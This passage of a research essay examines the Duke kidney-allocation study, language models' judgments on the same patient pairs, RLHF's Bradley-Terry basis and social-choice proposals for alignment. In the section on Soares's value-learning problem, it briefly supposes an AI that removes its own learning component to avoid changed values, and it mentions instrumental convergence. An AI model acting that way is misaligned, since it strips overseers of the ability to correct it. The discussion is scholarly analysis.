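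On the stability study's pairs, the models nearly always agreed with people in the easy cases but often disagreed with the majority in the hard ones. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Disagreeing with the majority means little on some of these pairs, one of which split people 53 to 47.

### How much depended on the set-up

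Some of these priorities changed when the researchers asked the same questions differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking above age when they answered all 28 questions in one conversation, but put age strictly above drinking when each question came in a fresh conversation. Also in fresh conversations, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient the question called "Patient A" when the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health.

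This is hard to describe as a model having the wrong values, or any settled values, about age and drinking. People are also inconsistent when a choice is close, but the Duke respondents' ranking was the same whichever patient appeared first.

In the 14-pair set, most people favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the one with fewer. Asking each question in a fresh conversation changed Claude's preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs.

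The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the usual temperature of 1, GPT-4o always chose a patient who had one drink a day over a patient who had two, but at 0 and 2 it always chose the patient who had two. Its choice on a question about dependents also reversed, in the opposite direction. Five other models show the same two reversals. This looks like a clerical error, and the researchers probably numbered the two questions differently in the two sets of runs. A real effect of temperature would be unlikely to appear at both extremes but not in between, and the reversals disappear almost entirely if the two questions' results are exchanged.

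### One model is not a population

On the 14 pairs, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. For the models tested in the first version of the paper, the figure ranged from 0.2 to about 6 per cent. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that models fail to reflect the variety of human moral judgment.

But the human figure measures how much people disagree with each other, while the model figure measures how often one model departs from its own usual answer. A closer comparison would be with one person answering the same questions many times. In the stability study, people went against their usual choice about 1 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 10 to 14 per cent on hard ones. Nine of the 14 pairs differ in a single feature and five involve trade-offs. If the nine were as easy as that study's easy pairs and the five as hard as its hard ones, one person would depart from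 their usual answers about (9 × 1 + 5 × 12) / 14 = 5 per cent of the time. That is within the models' range, so the more variable models may be about as changeable as a single person.

However, even one person's answers can change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) found in *Moral Change or Noise?* that simple AI models became worse at predicting people's answers as time passed.

In the revised paper, Dickerson and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that they do not mean to treat a model as a population. They want to know whether a system that many people consult gives answers in the same proportions as people would, because in practice a single model may answer the same question repeatedly.

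This is a good reason to measure the spread. A model that always chose YFH over ORH would give the minority no influence, though the Duke team's single list of scores gives it none either. If a model instead matched the human proportions, different hospitals would get different answers about the same two patients, which is the same problem raised by the random draws discussed earlier.

Matching the proportions may be technically possible. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026) reports that adding randomness inside language models as they answer brings their moral choices closer to people's, though it did not test this on kidney data. But varying a model's answers at random does not make them reflect anyone's reasons. Dickerson and colleagues recommend a better approach, which is to show the user several plausible answers and how common each one is. A doctor would then learn that people disagree,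 instead of receiving one answer chosen at random.

The reply also doesn't support another of the paper's claims, that people combine features more flexibly than models do, because people who each follow a strict rule can look flexible on average. Suppose that 60 per cent of people follow the strict "age first" rule and 40 per cent follow an equally strict rule that puts drinking first, then age, then health. None of them ever trades one feature off against another. Yet the eight profiles, in the order of the table, would win 100, 86, 60, 54, 46, 40, 14 and 0 per cent of their comparisons. That is the same ranking as in the Duke survey, and the middle four figures are all within four points of the real ones. The Duke team could check how many respondents followed a strict rule.

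### Learning from people's answers

The revised paper includes a fairer test, which compares a model with one person at a time. It uses the choices of 132 people from the study by McElfresh and colleagues, each of whom had judged 40 pairs. The researchers showed a model 20 of a person's choices and asked it to predict the other 20. The examples made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 57.2 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 59.9 to 54.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 58.5 to 64.2. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82.4 per cent, so the choices contained plenty of information that the language models did not use.

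This result is more damaging than the 17.3 per cent comparison. It suggests that these models could not have recreated the survey from a few of each respondent's answers.

Further training, known as fine-tuning, worked better. Dickerson and colleagues took the first 30 choices of each of the 132 people, 3,960 in all, and trained four openly available models to predict them. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model alone and trains a small set of added weights. They then tested the models on each person's last ten choices:

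| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% |
| Small neural network, trained only on these choices | | 76.6% |
| Decision tree, trained only on these choices | | 77.6% |

Guessing would get 50 per cent, so the models began only slightly above chance. Before training, they chose the lighter drinker much less often than people did, and afterwards they did so about as often as people.

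The best language model still did no better than a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients. A hospital that wanted to predict these choices would do better to use the tree, because it needs almost no computing power and anyone can read it.

Qwen, the tree and the small network may have performed so similarly because they had reached the same limit. The training questions described the patients but not the respondent, so each program had to make the same prediction for everyone. If 75 per cent of people would choose patient A, even the best program can only predict A and be wrong about the other 25 per cent.

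### Who flips the coin?

The researchers also repeated the 14 pairs with "Flip a coin" as a third option. People chose it about 30 per cent of the time in the original study. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, did so much less often than people. Changing the third option to "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin flip almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish.

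Fine-tuning made the models flip the coin, but in more than 60 per cent of the cases where a tuned model flipped, the person had picked a patient. The tuned models also failed to flip in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

Some of this failure was unavoidable. If people flip 30 per cent of the time, a model that flips at random will be wrong in 70 per cent of its flips, so the tuned models may have done only slightly better than chance. But whether someone flips depends partly on who they are, since 26 of the 132 people never flipped, and the models had no information about that. They learned roughly that people are sometimes undecided, but did not learn to predict when.

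### Models from 2026

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun of the 28 Duke pairs on models released that year. In the closest study, three of the same four researchers examined a different question about kidneys and got a very different result.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. It used scenarios from the Duke group's research on responsibility, in which patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke and patient A did not. B has since stopped, and the patients are otherwise identical, including in their outlook. The kidney can go to A, to B or to one of them at random.

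People gave the kidney to patient A 67.6 per cent of the time. The models chose at random 82.6 per cent of the time, even though, in a related set of scenarios, they held patient B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did. They rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Their ratings of B's fault also depended more on whether B could have known the risks. The models' average rating fell from 3.8 to 1.5 when B had no way of knowing, while people's ratings varied by only about 0.6.

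The wording of the random option explains little of this. When the researchers retested five of the models with "flip a coin" instead of "decide randomly", the share of random choices fell only from 79 to 74 per cent. It fell further, from 83 to 64 per cent, when all the models answered each question in a separate conversation, but random choices were still the majority.

Hosseini and colleagues think the results differ from those of the 2025 study because the scenarios differ. In the earlier study, patients differed in age, dependents or drinking, and a model could treat any of these as a legitimate reason to prefer one patient. For instance, drinking might have suggested a worse outlook, which the new scenarios rule out. This explanation is plausible, but most of the models changed too, so newer training could also be responsible.

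The follow-up also handles repeated answers more carefully. Its main comparisons count each version of a model as one observation, because ten nearly identical answers from the same model are not independent. A rerun of the Duke pairs should do the same. Thirty runs would take only 840 answers per model, plus another 840 with a coin flip allowed. Asking the questions both in one conversation and in separate ones would show whether a newer model has a stable order of priorities to compare with people's.

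## Was it value learning, and what did alignment research take from it?

The Duke study was value learning in a limited sense. Its algorithm took part of its objective from evidence about what people value, but the researchers never had to face the problems that made value learning a topic in AI safety. Companies now train language models with the same statistical formula the study used, but they did not get it from Duke. The study's clearest link to later alignment research is that two of its authors went on to argue that AI developers should use voting theory when people disagree about how a chatbot should behave.

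### What value learning meant in 2015

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) set out the problem in the same year the Duke team won its grant. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with very powerful AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented the paper as the last of six on the institute's research agenda.

Soares started from the fact that a computer does what its program specifies, which may differ from what the programmers meant. If they tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer, nothing in that goal rules out kidnapping people for experiments. Forbidding kidnapping wouldn't help much, because the system would use the closest alternative that nobody had thought to forbid. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's broader point that when a goal includes only some of the variables that matter, a system optimising it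 will often push the others to extreme values.

He suggested letting the system learn what to value from labelled examples, much as an image program learns to recognise cats. The system would predict the outcome of each available action, rate the outcomes, and take the action whose outcome it rated highest. New examples would change the ratings.

Soares expected problems with this. A system might predict that further examples would lower its rating of the outcome it was pursuing, and so remove the part of itself that learns from examples. Its model of the world might also change. Programmers who want diamond could label examples by counting carbon atoms, but if the system adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any "atoms" to count. Or it might learn the wrong lesson, as in an old story about a program meant to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs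 with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to recognise the weather.

Other researchers hoped to learn values by watching behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. If a commuter takes a slower route past a bakery every morning, the program might infer that she likes bread, or that she dislikes the main road. Since people don't always do what is best by their own lights, these methods commonly assume that better options are only more likely. When there are two options with rewards r(i) and r(j), the chance of choosing i is:

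exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

If we write p for exp(r), this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The Duke team's central step was therefore the same as in this kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to treat a choice as a noisy sign of a hidden value.

### What the Duke team could leave out

The kidney algorithm solved an integer program on each simulated day, using scores from a survey that had already ended, so nothing it did could affect what it learned. It also didn't need to work out what a "young" patient was, because that was an entry in the data.

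The algorithm also didn't have to judge unfamiliar cases, because respondents had compared every profile in the simulated pool with all seven others. With only eight profiles, a list of eight numbers was enough. Freedman and colleagues wrote that a machine trained on moral examples needs data varied enough to teach "genuine underlying moral principles", and that the AI of the time lacked the common sense to judge across many settings.

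The Duke study still involved some extrapolation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists three extrapolations needed in training a language model: from the responses people have judged to new responses, from the training questions to new questions, and from the people asked to the wider public. The Duke team faced the third and left it for later. It also extrapolated from choices about one kidney to sums of scores over whole matchings, which no respondent had judged.

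The scores had limited power because the algorithm used them only to break ties, but within a tie, a gap of any size settled who got the kidney. The main safeguard was that the algorithm had so few options. It could ignore how long a patient had been on dialysis, because the scores left that out, but it couldn't make those waits longer. Russell's warning about missing variables would apply in full to a program that managed the whole exchange and tried to raise the average score of its recipients. Such a program could discourage hospitals from registering 70-year-olds, or make the exchange inconvenient for heavy drinkers.

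The programmers also chose the algorithm's first goal, to make as many transplants as possible, so only the second goal was learned. The Duke team asked each person 28 questions and built a working program. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a project at the other extreme, which is to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system, even if the definition needs infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human.

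Soares wrote mainly about a system learning from its "operators" and only briefly about how it could act for everyone else, although he warned that a superintelligence controlled by a small group would be an enormous moral hazard. The Duke study went further in one respect, by starting with 289 people who disagreed, and this looks like the part of the work most relevant to alignment now.

### How the labels changed

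In 2016 Conitzer described the project as an effort to predict what people would decide, so that a program could make the same decisions. In the interview that Kumar reports, he dismissed rogue AI as a present danger. But he said human-like AI might be only "on the order of decades" away, and that it made sense to think about it somewhat in advance.

The next year, Freedman called the subject of her thesis "artificial morality", a term from an older field that studies how machines might behave morally. But she wrote more about catastrophe in the thesis than the team did in anything it published later. She explained the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek resources and protection from interference. She also described the "paperclip maximizer",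 an imaginary superintelligence that takes apart people and buildings for raw material. Freedman was already using the language of alignment, writing about "human-compatible" moral codes and about aligning decisions with human values.

For the 2018 conference version, Freedman and colleagues changed "Incorporate Human Values" in the title to "Align With Human Values" and chose "Moral AI" and "Ethical AI" as keywords. For the 2020 journal article, they kept "Moral AI" and replaced "Ethical AI" with "Human-compatible AI". The new keyword probably reflects Freedman's move to the University of California, Berkeley, which has a Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2020 she also presented her follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, at an AI safety workshop.

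There is little evidence that this machine ethics project turned into an alignment project. The 2018 and 2020 abstracts are almost word for word the same, the method did not change, and the 2020 article still discusses its approach under the heading "Artificial morality". Although the labels moved towards AI safety, the 2020 text has, if anything, slightly less to do with it, since it drops the discussion of superintelligence except for the remark about a computer told to minimise harm.

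### The same formula in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to make a language model more helpful and less harmful. People see two responses to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

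Halpern and colleagues give the usual assumption behind the reward model. If r(y) is the number for response y, the chance that someone prefers y to z is:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(r(y)) turns this into exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward as the logarithm of a Duke-style score.

The Duke study and alignment research on reward learning seem to have developed in parallel. None of the journal article's 46 references is about inverse reinforcement learning or learning rewards from human comparisons. Most are about kidney exchange, machine ethics and voting. Christiano and colleagues published an early RLHF paper in 2017, the year the Duke surveys ended. Both groups used a formula much older than either project. Halpern and colleagues trace one of its main properties to the mathematician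 Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry discovered it independently.

That property has an implication for the Duke scores that the Duke papers don't mention. When the scores fit as well as possible, the model's average predicted win rate for each option equals the option's actual win rate. For example, the scores predict that YRH, the young, healthy light drinker, will win 81 per cent of comparisons with YRC, 91 per cent with YFH, and so on up to 99.7 per cent with OFC. Several of these predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the average is 94.0 per cent, the share of comparisons that YRH actually won.

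This is why the Duke scores rank the profiles as a Borda count would. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that reward models do the same if the model can give every response its own score and the developers know how the whole population would judge every pair. So a company that believes it is only estimating how good a response is may in effect be running a Borda count election. The Borda count favours options acceptable to many people over options with strong but narrower support, which critics say rewards blandness.

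Data cleaning can change the rule used to combine people's judgments. When several people judge the same pair, developers often record only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the Duke data, the old light drinker (ORH) beats three other profiles by a majority, and the young heavy drinker with cancer (YFC) beats four. Keeping only the majority choices would therefore have ranked YFC above ORH, reversing their order in the published scores.

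The two methods differ mainly in what happens after the fitting. A reward model is usually a neural network that has to score responses nobody has judged, so changing its parameters to fit one response affects its scores for others. According to Halpern and colleagues, this can make a model rank one response below another that everyone liked less. The Duke team's direct scores avoid this problem as long as each respondent is consistent, because each of the eight profiles has its own score, but those scores can't be used to rank a new profile.

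Developers also control how hard they push the language model towards high rewards. In the ideal case, the trained model produces response y with a probability proportional to:

(original probability of y) × exp(β·r(y))

A larger β pushes the model more strongly toward responses with higher rewards. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.39, the gap between YFH and ORH on the logarithmic scale, a model trained with a β of 1 produces the higher-reward response 60 per cent of the time. That is close to the 62 per cent of Duke respondents who chose YFH. With a β of 10, the figure is 98 per cent. When matchings tie, the kidney algorithm behaves as if β were infinite, because the higher score always wins. Developers limit β partly because a language model can go wrong in many more ways than a choice between two matchings can.

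Halpern and colleagues note that a single comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per person, and some assumptions about how people choose, researchers can work out what mix of views the population holds. The Duke team collected 28 comparisons from each person, so researchers could still recover this information from the original answers, though not from the scores.

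### The case for voting theory

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues applied these concerns to language models. The paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and Russell was one of its twelve authors.

RLHF methods treat people's answers as noisy evidence of one true reward function. If people want different things, training still combines their answers, but nobody has chosen how. Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, needs fewer human ratings, but somebody must still decide who writes the list. Since developers can't avoid combining people's views, Conitzer and colleagues want them to do it deliberately, using methods whose strengths and faults social choice theorists have studied for decades. They expect this to be fairer, catch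 more mistakes and win wider support.

They illustrate why the choice of method matters with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same votes produce a different winner under each of three voting methods. A Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices. Four of C's supporters then move to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs method uses head-to-head majorities. Twelve voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, which forms a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

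In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must either let one person dictate the result or break some other reasonable-sounding condition. One condition is that the group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Duke scores break this condition because they put ORH above YFC, even though YFC narrowly won their direct comparison.

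This makes the results depend on which options the survey includes. Conitzer and colleagues are especially worried about "clones", options so similar that people treat them alike. A chatbot can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, and under a Borda count the number of near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins.

The kidney survey would have had the same weakness if it had used finer categories. YFH won 1,278 comparisons and ORH won 1,135. By the counts in Freedman's thesis, ORH beat ORC, the old light drinker with cancer in remission, 259 times, and YFH beat ORC 197 times. Suppose the team had added three patients almost identical to ORC, perhaps aged 71, 72 and 73, and respondents had treated them exactly like ORC. ORH would then have 1,912 wins to YFH's 1,869 and would win every tie between the two, even though 180 of the 289 respondents still preferred YFH. A real system with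 finer age categories would contain similar near-copies.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives an option less weight the more near-copies it has. Four versions of ORC would then count roughly as one, and YFH would move back ahead. But someone must first decide when two patients are nearly the same, which is partly a moral question.

Conitzer and colleagues also propose ways to build voting into training. In one, a jury, rather than one person, ranks each set of responses, and an explicit voting rule combines the jurors' rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a program learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. Developers then use it to simulate a representative sample of the public and combine the predicted ratings. A more radical version would skip the final training and hold a simulated vote every time someone asks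 the chatbot a question.

The juries are the safer proposal because they use people's actual answers. Simulated votes are only as accurate as the predictions behind them, and the language models in the previous section were poor at predicting individuals' choices between kidney patients.

### What can be traced back to the kidneys

Simulated voters resemble the Duke team's 2017 suggestion that programs could model individual people and let the models vote. Conitzer co-wrote both papers, but the 2024 paper compares its version to two more recent projects by other researchers, so the shared authorship doesn't prove that the idea came from Duke.

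The 2024 paper makes little direct use of the kidney work. It cites the Duke study as an example of recruiting people through Mechanical Turk, in the same list as a paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Both groups had asked whoever was available, and Conitzer and colleagues think the choice of whom to ask deserves more thought. They also cite the study of indecision by McElfresh and colleagues as evidence that people may not have settled answers. They do not use the Duke scores or the tie-breaking method.

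The stronger link is the questions that Freedman and Conitzer took from the study into their later work. Freedman's first paper at Berkeley dealt with the disagreement that a single list of scores hides. The 2024 paper cites her later work when it criticises RLHF for relying on unrealistic models of how people decide and for paying too little attention to how much they differ. Those were two of the main weaknesses of the kidney study. The study can't take sole credit, since many RLHF researchers met the same difficulties without it. But Freedman and Conitzer had already tried to turn a divided public's answers into one set of numbers, so they were well placed to recognise the problem when it appeared in chatbots.

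Later work has drawn on the 2024 paper more than on the kidney method. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), which applies learning theory to collective decisions about AI, cites that paper. The 2025 study by Dickerson and colleagues did use the kidney survey, but as a record of human judgment on 28 pairs to compare language models against. This is a sensible use of a small, clean dataset, even though the respondents did not represent the public.

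The Duke researchers also continued their work under the name "moral AI". In 2024 Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer published *Moral AI and How We Get There*, a book for general readers. That November, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's non-profit arm was funding a Duke project, led by Sinnott-Armstrong, on algorithms that predict people's moral judgments in medicine, law and business. The award was part of a three-year, $1 million grant due to end in 2025. The project's aim is close to the one Conitzer described in 2016. The grant shows that OpenAI was interested in the approach, but not that it used any of the results in its models.

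### Are preferences the wrong target?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think better ways of combining preferences would not solve the real problem. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A voting rule can limit such people's influence, but that doesn't explain why their preferences deserve less weight than anyone else's.

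Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made a broader criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argued that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They proposed instead aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. We similarly expect a doctor or a judge to follow standards that differ from their own wishes and from those of the person in front of them.

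The Duke study fits this proposal better than the word "preferences" suggests. Both surveys asked how someone responsible for allocating kidneys ought to decide, whereas RLHF often has people judge only which of two responses is better. However, the Duke scores lost most of this moral content because they recorded people's choices but not their reasons.

A good reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that people also disagree about standards. Halpern and colleagues observe that the constitution in constitutional AI itself comes from combining people's views about principles, and that someone must still decide what to do when the principles conflict. If patients and surgeons negotiate a standard for kidney exchange and can't agree about drinking, they will need a rule to settle it. So the criticism is more convincing as an objection to the questions in surveys than to combining the answers.

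Conitzer and colleagues sketch a method that would record some of the reasons behind people's judgments. Each person would rank the options and also say how well each option satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to judge by each principle separately, then combine those judgments by treating each principle as a voter. For kidneys, the list might include saving the most years of life, giving everyone an equal chance, and holding people responsible for their choices. The people running an exchange could then learn which of these principles led people to penalise drinking.

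This would still not settle which principles to include. Freedman acknowledged the underlying difficulty in her thesis, writing that popular vote does not determine morality. Correcting people's answers afterwards has its own risks. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people's inconsistent answers reflect any "true" values, and whether someone with the power to correct the answers might use it to remove inconvenient ones.
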